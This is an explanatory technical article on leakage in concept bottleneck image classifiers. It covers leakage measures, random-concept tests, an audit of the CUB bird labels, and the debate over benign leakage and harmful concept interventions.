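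The vectors can also contain information that the label predictor barely uses. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. The training robots had six kinds of foot, each with its own concept, while the test robots had ten. For a robot with an unfamiliar kind of foot, all six foot concepts were false, so the named concepts did not distinguish pointy feet from flat ones. Yet a probe trained on the CEM's vectors for such robots could distinguish them with over 99 percent accuracy. A probe trained on familiar robots was 30 to 90 percent accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The label predictor, also trained only on familiar robots, made little use of the information.

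A side channel bypasses the named concept scores. Some designers add one on purpose, such as a direct connection from the image or an extra unnamed score, hoping it will capture what the named concepts miss. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some uses of leakage, counts these bypasses as leakage. They also don't reliably keep the named scores free of other information. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model an unnamed third score for the missing property, the new score did not consistently capture that property and sometimes held information about the two named ones.

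### Putting a number on leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that soft scores add about the label once the hard values are known:

I(y; soft | hard) = H(y | hard) − H(y | soft, hard)

In the striped example, the hard value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label and the soft score leaves none, so leakage is 1 bit. To estimate leakage in real models, Ragkousis and Parbhoo grow a decision tree on hard concepts, then check whether soft scores can split any of the tree's final groups further, with the same minimum group size. They estimate leakage as the fall in label entropy from such a split. This also shows which images are affected, since only some groups may split further.

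Parisini and colleagues compare each predicted score ĉᵢ with the concept's true value cᵢ. Their concept-task leakage (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ; y) / H(y))

In the striped example, the score contains 1 bit of information about the label, and the true value contains none. The label's entropy is 1 bit, so CTL = 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the maximum. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

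A score can also reveal too much about other concepts. Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures this for a pair i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the second term accounts for concepts that are actually correlated. Suppose half of all images are spotted, independently of stripes, and the higher score in each pair in the striped example marks spotted images instead of class 1. Suppose also that "spotted" has a perfect hard score. The two scores then share 1 bit of information. The "striped" score takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the entropy of the "spotted" score is 1 bit. ICL is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71.

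Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, avoid estimating information at all. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, they train one linear classifier on true values and another on predicted scores, and compare their F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.) Concepts with little connection to the label should predict it badly, so an advantage for the predicted scores suggests leakage. The measure is

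leakage = average gap, counting negative gaps as 0 / (1 − average F1 from true values)

On pictures of simple 3D shapes, one standard concept bottleneck model predicted its concepts almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.99, but had leakage of 0.18. On celebrity photographs, a model that had learned its concepts from another AI model's annotations had leakage of 0.99. The classifiers used to measure leakage are linear, so they can miss information that is present. A linear classifier can make only one cut in the striped scores, which gets at most three of the four groups right. Measured leakage would therefore stay below its maximum even though the label can be fully read from the scores.

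### Where the measures go wrong

Parisini and colleagues tested CTL and ICL against interventions, in which they gave models the true concept values. They built pairs of models with almost identical accuracy on labels and concepts. In one pair, both models had perfect accuracy on both, but when given the true concept values, one did as well as a predictor trained on those values and the other fell 67 points short. CTL and ICL correctly identified the leakier model in every pair. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

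Both measures can still be zero when the scores reveal the label completely. Suppose half of all images have a dark background, whatever their class. One concept's score secretly encodes whether the background is dark, and another's encodes whether exactly one of "dark background" and "class 1" is true. Neither score alone gives any information about the label or about the other score, so CTL and ICL are both 0, but a predictor given both scores can always work out the label. CTL can also be zero when a score has lost as much information about its own concept as it has gained from elsewhere.

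Skirzyński and colleagues' robot benchmark shows a different gap. Besides CTL and ICL, it includes a test that replaces the model's concept scores with its own answers, rounded to present or absent. This corrects none of the model's answers, so any fall in accuracy means the model was relying on something beyond them. The two leakage scores come from a single training run. The last column covers only the robots that received interventions and averages over different limits on the number of concepts replaced.

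| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM (each concept is a probability distribution) | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM (trains concepts and label together) | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM hardly leaks as measured by CTL and ICL. But until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so we can infer little about its predictions from its clean concept scores. Its accuracy falls when an intervention forces it to use the concepts. The standard model's scores do contain some extra information about the label, but rounding them doesn't reduce its accuracy, so its predictions evidently don't depend on that information. CTL measures what the scores contain, which may differ from what the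 model relies on.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other behavioural tests. One shuffles the concept annotations among the training images and retrains the model, so the annotations carry no information about the image or its label. Good accuracy after that must come from leakage. The other compares a model's accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions with its accuracy when it uses the true concept values. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in either test. A "label-free" model, which learns its concepts without human annotation, leaked strongly because its label predictor predicted the class from continuous scores.

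In an ordinary concept bottleneck, a fall in accuracy after an intervention supplies the true concept values is good evidence of leakage, but Parisini and colleagues warn that leakage can be present without a fall. CEMs are often trained with interventions, which can lead the encoder to put more information about the label into whichever vector matches the concept's true value. Correcting a concept then selects the more informative vector, so accuracy improves partly because of leakage.

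CTL and ICL are also hard to estimate, because soft scores are continuous and only a finite sample is available. Parisini and colleagues estimate both from the distances between neighbouring data points. The bias of this method depends on how many numbers each representation contains, so they don't subtract an estimate for a concept's single true value from one for a CEM's 16-number vector. Calculating CTL from the CEM's probabilities avoids this problem but misses information held in the vectors. As concept supervision increased, leakage in the probabilities fell, while the vectors came to hold more information about other concepts.

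### Do more accurate concepts leak less?

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the same quantities by smoothing the scores into continuous curves, so they can penalize leakage during training. Before adding this penalty, they examined a jointly trained model that classifies illustrated news articles with 98.1 percent accuracy. They divided its concepts into three groups by how far the scores were from the annotated values. Concepts with moderate or high accuracy had significantly lower CTL than poorly detected ones, and concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL.

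This is compatible with Debole and colleagues' finding of leakage in nearly perfect concepts, because the two papers measure accuracy differently. In the striped example, accuracy after rounding is 100 percent, and AUC is 1 because every striped image scores higher than every unstriped one. But the typical distance between a score and its true value (the root mean square error, which Moreau and colleagues used) is 0.29. If that distance were zero, every score would equal its true value and nothing could leak.

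Low concept accuracy is a reason to suspect leakage, but high accuracy does not rule it out. With scores of 0.99 and 0.98 for striped images, and 0.02 and 0.01 for the rest, the distance falls to 0.016, but CTL is still 1. Moreau and colleagues' result is also a correlation within one kind of model, and its annotations came from automated similarity scores instead of human judgement.

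## Testing whether concept names account for the accuracy

Most measures of leakage compare a concept's score with its true value, so they need human annotations. Many newer models lack these annotations because AI systems supply both the list of concepts and the labels. Researchers can test these models by replacing the meaningful concepts with random words, or with random directions in the space of activations, and retraining the rest of the model. Accuracy will fall if the real concepts were contributing something that random ones can't. If it doesn't fall, it doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, so the names in the explanation don't account for it.

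### Why random concepts can work

The test matters most for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which people build on top of an existing network without changing its weights. Each concept is a direction in the network's activations, and a label predictor learns from the scores along those directions.

Suppose a network describes each photograph with just two activations, a₁ and a₂, and answers "gull" when a₁ is larger. Someone picks two directions at random and names them "red belly" and "long beak":

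"red belly" = a₁ + 2a₂

"long beak" = 3a₁ − a₂

Two equations are enough to solve for two unknowns, so the scores still contain everything the activations did. a₁ − a₂ equals 3/7 of the "long beak" score minus 2/7 of the "red belly" score. A label predictor with those two weights gives the network's original answer for every photograph. Its explanation would be that long beaks count towards "gull" and red bellies count against it, although neither score has anything to do with beaks or bellies.

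The same argument works for a network with d activations and d random directions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that fewer directions are enough if the activations vary along only m independent directions, with m smaller than d. Let the columns of a matrix U be those m directions, and let each row of a matrix P be one of K random concepts. The scores are then s = P × activations, and the label predictor can recover the activations exactly:

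activations = U (PU)⁺ s

Here ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by a matrix whose columns are linearly independent. With random directions, PU has linearly independent columns with probability 1 whenever K is at least m. The predictor can then recover the activations and apply the original network's weights to them.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. To cover curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about when random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. The number of directions needed grows linearly with the surface's dimension m, but only logarithmically with d. The label predictor may then have to be nonlinear. Nobody has proved that activations always lie near such a surface, but even if they don't, the expected error from using random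 concepts approaches zero as K approaches d.

Earlier studies found that random words could match the accuracy of real concepts once the list of concepts was about half as long as the list of activations. Concept names therefore matter least for accuracy when the list is long.

### When the predictor hides bad concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tried random directions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Adding more directions closed the accuracy gap with a network that had no bottleneck. Models with meaningful concepts from the usual sources were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

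A model can detect every concept correctly even when random directions would have given the same accuracy, so this result doesn't prove that the meaningful concepts were wrong. To check whether the concepts were detected correctly, the researchers used artificial images of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. They knew the correct rule for deriving the 36 classes from the concepts, so they could apply it in place of the trained label predictor. The rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

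| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP, which matches images to text | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, which searches images for named things | 85% | 100% | 4% |

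The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row. With the correct rule, the model that learned from Grounding DINO barely beat guessing, which would give about 3 percent. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts, but the model's concept accuracy was still 85 percent because each object has only a few concepts and "absent" is usually the right answer.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out during training, but errors that correlate with the activations don't. If a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" direction will partly become a water direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest measuring the correlation between labelling errors and activations. On their own data, this measure ranked Grounding DINO slightly ahead of CLIP (0.142 against 0.152, where lower is better), even though the correct rule did far worse with Grounding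 DINO's concepts. Their check for concepts learned from different images did better. It measures how easily a simple classifier can tell the two sets of images apart, and its results had a correlation above 0.9 with the resulting concept errors.

### Limiting how many concepts each decision uses

If long concept lists cause the trouble, one remedy is to use only a short list for each decision. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises cats partly by "body paint" and "doors", which are vehicle concepts. The paper's design arranges the classes in a tree. One branch point might separate animals from vehicles and a later one cats from dogs. Each branch point has its own concepts, so those used to tell cars from lorries play no part in telling cats from dogs. The probability of "cat" is a learned constant times the product of the branch probabilities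 on the path to it.

Suppose the network has 512 activations and each branch point has 20 concepts. Twenty random directions preserve much less of the activations than 500 would, so nonsense concepts should help less. Wang and Paschke report that nonsense concepts did help less, and that accuracy with real concepts matched that of an ordinary flat list of the same total length. However, the tree doesn't ensure that a direction named "whiskers" responds to whiskers, and 20 random scores may still be enough to separate two branches that are easy to tell apart.

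### Nonsense names such as "bird pizza"

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced the concept names in VLG-CBM, an existing method that uses Grounding DINO to search photographs for each named concept and trains the concept scores on what it finds. For a set of bird photographs, they changed every name to the word "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made Grounding DINO more likely to find a match in at least some photographs.

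The model with nonsense names was about as accurate as the ordinary network, which reached 76.67 percent. It also needed only one or two concepts for each prediction. To count these, De Santis and colleagues multiply each concept's score by its weight and find how many of the largest products, ignoring signs, are needed to reach 95 percent of the total. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is three.

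The cause is class-conditioned annotation, not random projection, since a list this short can't preserve the network's activations. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes in advance and looks for it only in photographs of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to the Laysan albatross, it can be labeled present only in photographs of that species, so learning to detect it is almost the same as learning to detect the species. A reviewer might take the resulting very short explanation as a good sign, but it is circular.

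De Santis and colleagues then used Grounding DINO to search every photograph for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names. With about five concepts per prediction, real names gave 69.12 percent accuracy, only slightly more than random words. This fuller annotation is slow, which helps explain the appeal of the shortcut. De Santis and colleagues estimate that annotating ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million training images, would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

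Their own method takes concepts from the network instead of guessing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are mostly inactive, finds candidate concepts, and a multimodal language model names them and labels a sample of images. With five concepts per prediction, accuracy was 73.70 percent, clearly better than with random words. With ten or more, that advantage largely disappeared. Random words did much better than chance even when there were few concepts, so limiting the number of concepts only reduces the problem.

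### Shuffled labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles concept annotations among the training images, which is also a substitution test because it keeps the names but removes their link to the images. On CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts, the label-free model was 64.8 percent accurate with CLIP's real similarity ratings and 65.3 percent accurate with the shuffled ones. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of a model with hard concept scores from 62.0 percent to 1.0 percent, which is chance.

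Training on shuffled ratings presumably gives the label-free model 892 more or less arbitrary directions, enough to preserve most of what the label predictor needs. The result shows that the model's accuracy doesn't require meaningful concepts. But the label-free method normally discards concepts it fails to learn, and this filter would have removed every shuffled concept, so the experiment had to run without it.

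A model that fails after shuffling isn't necessarily using the right evidence either. Its accuracy must depend on the concept labels, but the labels may themselves encode the class, as they did in the most widely used bird dataset.

### How tidier labels changed what bird classifiers learn

Researchers usually test concept bottleneck models on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the set of photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. In the original data, one crowdworker per photograph recorded which of 312 attributes were present and how certain they were of each judgement. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked an attribute as present in most photographs of a species, Koh and colleagues labelled it present in all of them, and otherwise absent from all of them. They then dropped attributes that were present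 in too few species, which left 112.

The vote was meant to reduce noise, and it gave every species a single description. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species-wide labels with the original annotations for the same 112 attributes. The two agreed on about 82 percent of photograph–attribute pairs. Agreement was only 84 percent when the workers were fully certain, so hesitant guesses explain little of the mismatch.

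Almost two thirds of the disagreements were attributes that a worker had seen but the species-wide label omitted. This can happen when the sexes look different. If males have a red breast but appear in only 40 percent of a species' photographs, the vote removes "red breast" from every photograph's label. In the remaining disagreements, the label included an attribute that the worker had not seen, such as a leg colour when the bird's legs were hidden.

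These labels change what concept accuracy measures. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would score about 82 percent, while one that recognised the species and looked up its description could score 100 percent without checking any attributes. The standard concept bottleneck model and the CEM in the audit both scored about 95 percent against these labels and 81 percent against the original annotations.

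Tests of interventions on CUB have the same weakness. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting five concepts raised the new model's species accuracy from 72.4 to 96.9 percent. The corrections came from the species-wide labels, so each was a clue to the species even when the photograph didn't show the attribute.

### What the attributes can support

Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor to name the species from the original attribute annotations alone. The best was right 37.5 percent of the time. With species-wide labels, the standard model reached 72.6 percent and the CEM 76.9 percent.

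Saralajew and colleagues treat 37 percent as the middle of a "reference band", not as a ceiling. Each photograph had only one annotator, who sometimes marked attributes of parts that weren't visible. An image model may also pick up legitimate detail that yes-or-no labels can't express, such as how yellow a wing is. If a model's accuracy is above 70 percent, the source of the extra information needs explaining, but the accuracy doesn't prove that the model is misusing its concepts.

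The CEM's accuracy comes partly from a side channel: its internal vectors carry information that its concept scores don't. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the CEM on the original annotations, it was 67.5 percent accurate. A linear probe given only its concept scores reached 52.2 percent, while a probe given its internal vectors reached 68.6 percent.

By contrast, the scores of the standard model trained on species-wide labels already contain most of the information needed to identify the species. A probe recovered the species from them 69.0 percent of the time, and 68.5 percent after rounding. Rounding offers little protection here because eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 possibilities, and this model gives 112 answers for 200 species.

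Saralajew and colleagues suspected that the scores reflected evidence from the whole 224-by-224-pixel photograph. They built a series of models in which each concept score depends only on the small patch that best matches the concept. They trained the models using only the concept labels, then tested whether a linear probe could predict the species from the scores.

| What a concept score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
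|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the first model evidently came from beyond a local patch. But the 29-point fall to the second row isn't an exact measure of improper evidence, because some attributes, such as shape, need a wider view, and changing the network may have altered more than the patch size. The 43 and 37 percent figures are close but not directly comparable, because the first comes from species-wide labels and the second from the original annotations. When the 33-pixel model also learned from the original annotations, its scores gave only 25 percent accuracy.

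Training the 33-pixel model on the species label as well as the concepts raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent. Even with small patches and a separate set of features for each concept, this training made the scores less accurate measures of the concepts they were named after and more useful for predicting the species.

### Recognising a wing by looking at the head

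The patch models also let researchers check where in the image the evidence for each score comes from. CUB records the positions of body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues could measure how often the best-matching patch lay close to the part named in the concept. They compared two versions of the 33-pixel model that differed only in their training labels, and counted only concepts that were present and that the model had detected.

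| Part named by the concept | Close to the part, species-wide labels | Close to the part, original annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

This is the clearest evidence that tidying the labels changed what the model learned. With species-wide labels, "yellow wing" has the same value in every photograph of a species, including those where the wing is hidden. The model can therefore predict the label from anything that identifies the species, and a bird's head usually identifies it well. The original annotations vary from photograph to photograph, which makes this shortcut less reliable. They don't solve the problem for tails and legs, which are small and often near the edge of the bird.

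Blurring parts of the photographs gave a similar result. In the patch model with species-wide labels, where scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts for those parts by only 0.135.

Blurring the part that a concept names lowered the CEM's score for that concept by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

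Saralajew and colleagues' results suggest how an intervention could go wrong, though they didn't test any. A reviewer might see that a bird's wing isn't yellow and correct the score for "yellow wing". If the label predictor has learned to treat that score as evidence from the head, the correction makes it more likely to predict a different species, even if the head was clearly visible.

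## What it costs to restrict a model to readable concepts

If a label predictor receives more information than the concept names express, an obvious remedy is to remove the extra information. The explanation then becomes a better guide to the prediction, but the model may become less accurate. The drop in accuracy depends mainly on how much information the named concepts provide about the label, and researchers disagree about whether to accept it.

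### Closing the extra channels

Rounding each score to present or absent removes the fine differences between scores, such as the one between 0.9 and 0.6 that revealed the label in the striped example. Alshami and colleagues compared models with hard (rounded) and soft scores on three sets of images. The hard scores had almost no leakage, as measured by CTL. They were also purer, meaning each true concept matched one score much better than it matched any other. But rounding can't remove information contained in the encoder's mistakes or in the pattern across many scores.

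Independent training changes the label predictor instead. The predictor learns from true concept values, so it never learns to use any extra information that finer differences between the encoder's scores may contain. It therefore can't make up for concepts missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga found that shortening the list of bird concepts hurt independently trained models more than models that leak freely.

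Sparsity limits how many concepts contribute to a prediction, so the scores can carry less information together and the reader has less to check. It needn't reduce accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a trained network, finds the inputs with the largest errors, and adds concepts for evidence the network uses but the current list doesn't cover. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods. But each remaining score can still leak information, as the "striped" score did.

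*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a direct penalty on the information that the concept scores hold about the image, while preserving what they hold about the label. Across six kinds of concept model and three benchmarks, the penalised versions consistently performed better than the versions without the penalty, perhaps because they discarded detail irrelevant to the task.

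A penalty of this kind doesn't necessarily target leakage, because leaked information about the label is useful for the task. The leaky "striped" score holds 2 bits about the image, one for stripes and one for the label. A hard score holds 1 bit about the image and none about the label. Suppose training adds 1 point for each bit about the label and subtracts β points for each bit about the image. The leaky score then gets 1 − 2β points and the hard score gets −β, so the leaky score gets more points whenever β is below 1.

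*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a model with a stricter penalty, which removes whatever a score contains beyond its own concept. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, this model identified bird species with 74 percent accuracy, slightly higher than any other model. But its concept accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 95 or 96 percent for the other models, so its scores matched their named concepts less well.

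In models built on an existing network, a linear label predictor can recover the network's original answers from meaningless scores, as in the gull example. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a nonlinear layer between the scores and the predictor to prevent this. They then narrow the accuracy gap by training the model to imitate a classifier without a bottleneck. The protection must depend on the particular layer used, since Schmalwasser and colleagues' result about random concepts extends to nonlinear predictors.

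### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and in surveys people tend to put accuracy ahead of interpretability. If the named concepts can't determine the label, the model has to get the missing information from the image some other way. Researchers should therefore aim to let that information through without making corrections less effective.

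Leakage that achieves this is "benign". To define it, Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual that a correction leaves alone, Rᵢ. All the residuals together are R. The leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, other concepts' representations) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | other concepts)

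Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the named concepts. Localisation means that the correctable part of a concept's representation contains the information that the concept provides about the label.

Suppose four equally common bird species each have a different combination of wing colour (black or white) and bill length (long or short), and "black wings" is the only named concept. Knowing the wing colour leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species, so sufficiency requires the residual to encode bill length. If the residual also encoded wing colour, sufficiency would still hold, but localisation would fail. The named concept would then add 0 bits to the information in the residual instead of 1, and correcting it might not change the predicted species.

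The localisation formula can also fail when the two parts are cleanly separated. In the earlier example, where the label is the number of heads from two coins, the first coin alone gives 0.5 bits of information about the label, but it gives 1 bit to someone who already knows the second coin. The two sides of the formula therefore differ even if the residual contains only the second coin.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the usual training objective:

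total loss = label error + λ × concept error + λ_int × label error with all named concepts set to their true values

To compute the new term, the training program runs the encoder, overwrites every named concept with its annotated value, leaves the residual as it is, and runs the label predictor again. If the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this term can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

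The data determine H(Y|C), so training can lower the term only by raising I(Y;R|C), which sufficiency requires. Independent training is the extreme case in which λ_int is so large that the other terms no longer matter.

The new term does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The true concept values already arrive in a known place, so using them there is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. An experiment with an ordinary network supports this. Training included the new term but no error term for predicting concepts, and the program overwrote 22 of the network's internal units with true concept values. Those units still came to track the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81.

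### A test with 22 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird photographs from CUB, using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model, which had 22 named scores and 500 unnamed ones and was trained with the new term, identified 73.3 percent of the birds correctly. An independently trained model with only the 22 named scores identified 47.6 percent. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Corrections also raised the leaky model's accuracy, and after several of them it was more accurate than the non-leaky model was with all 22 concepts correct.

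Both models had linear label predictors, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights. For each species, the five scores with the largest weights in the leaky model included an average of 4.31 of the non-leaky model's top five. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. A leaky model trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. By this measure, the new term made the leaky model use the named concepts much as the non-leaky model does.

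However, the comparison covers only the largest weights. Five hundred unnamed scores with small weights could together affect the decision more than five named ones. They evidently matter, because the leaky model outperforms the non-leaky model even when the non-leaky model is given the true values of all 22 concepts. A reader could see nearly the same five concepts in both explanations, but those concepts would account for less of the leaky model's decision.

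The main legibility objection to leakage is that readers can't reconstruct the decision from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than a partial explanation of an inaccurate one. But an incomplete list only prevents a full explanation of the correct label. If a model has hard scores and a simple predictor, a reader can still work out its prediction from the concepts, even when that prediction is wrong. An auditor would lose this ability with a leaky model, though someone who only wants accurate predictions might not need it.

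The new term also works less well when corrections overwrite the leaked information. On animal photographs, using 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained models with ordinary soft scores and the new term began with higher accuracy than independently trained ones, but their accuracy fell as corrections replaced the scores that carried the leaked information. A separate residual avoids this, but it can memorise the training images. On a dataset of scenes with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75 percent of the residual units during training to discourage memorisation.

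### Corrections that make predictions worse

In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and four other researchers published a partial rebuttal. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

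In an invented example, a model chooses a drug dose from two independent facts about a patient, A and B, each true for half of all patients. Only A is a named concept, and the residual carries B.

| | B is false | B is true |
|---|---|---|
| A is false | 1 mg | 101 mg |
| A is true | 102 mg | 2 mg |

The model gets both facts right for 99 percent of patients and both wrong for the rest, whose doses are off by only 1 mg. For example, a patient for whom both facts are false should get 1 mg but gets 2 mg. If a clinician corrects A, the model combines the right value of A with the wrong value of B and recommends 101 mg. Localisation holds exactly, and the residual is only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. The correction makes the outcome worse because the predictor learned to combine a concept score and a residual that are wrong for the same patients.

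The new training term doesn't rule this out in practice, because it covers only the case where every concept is correct. A reviewer with hundreds of concepts to check will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore propose another term that penalises any rise in label error when one more concept is corrected. They estimate this term during training from random sets of corrections, since 50 concepts allow about 10¹⁵ sets.

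They tested both terms on bird photographs, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For each list, they trained models with an unnamed side channel and then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With only Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the label error on average. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding the second term reduced this share to 51.4 percent and cut the largest rise in error by 92.6 percent. Species accuracy was about 78 percent with both terms, one, or neither, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

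The 91.2 percent figure exaggerates the damage because it counts every rise, however small. The largest rise in each order of corrections averaged 0.0054, compared with an average rise of 0.0198 after all corrections in models trained with neither term. Reviewers also don't choose corrections at random, so they may do better by picking obvious errors, or worse by correcting one of several related concepts and leaving an implausible combination. The damage tended to be greater when the list of concepts left more of the label unexplained, which is also when leakage improves accuracy most.

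### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Side channels can also fail when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added random black and white specks to test images and then corrected the concepts. In a standard concept bottleneck model, a correction replaces the concept's score with a constant, so once every concept is corrected, the predictor receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In a CEM, a correction selects one of two vectors, but the network computed both from the noisy image, so the noise still affects the predictor's input. On bird photographs, the CEM was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected.

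The paper calls this leakage poisoning and proposes a minimum standard for corrections. Once someone has supplied a set of true concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those values. Most of the models with side channels often fell below an estimate of this standard on noisy images. In those cases, a reviewer who corrected the model's concepts would have got more accurate predictions by ignoring the image and using the concepts alone.

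A new model in the paper, MixCEM, reduces the problem by shrinking the part of each vector that depends on the image when the model is unsure about the concept:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent part

Here p is the concept's predicted probability and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The model keeps 92 percent of the image-dependent part when p is 0.99 and none when p is 0.5. Noise tends to make the model's predictions less certain, so it relies more on the fixed part. On noisy animal photographs with few named concepts, this raised accuracy after corrections by up to about 48 percent over the CEM. Without corrections, MixCEM's accuracy still fell sharply under noise. On bird photographs with a quarter of the concepts, specks on 5 percent of pixels lowered it from 74.5 to 29.7 percent, while the CEM's fell from 74.4 to 24.1 percent.

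Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shifts can make leakage unsafe, but sees reliance on misleading correlations as a general problem of neural networks. It is, but concept corrections are supposed to help people with these images. A radiologist can often still recognise a bone spur on a poor scan, but correcting the model is useful only if it responds properly.

### Whether readable models must be less accurate

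Both sides of the dispute over leakage accept that a strict bottleneck can reduce accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns tabular data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past crimes. Rudin says that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared the features properly.

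COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, requires more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. The shorter model may do better in practice, because people make mistakes when they fill in forms. If they get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

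Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Accuracy improved significantly when the team used their understanding of the results to correct the data and discard false assumptions. The most accurate models they found were simple ones with features refined in this way.

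Rudin points out that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. A reviewer who deletes awkward concepts from a finished bottleneck does roughly this. The deletion causes the resulting loss of accuracy, and a designer who had looked for better concepts from the start might have avoided it.

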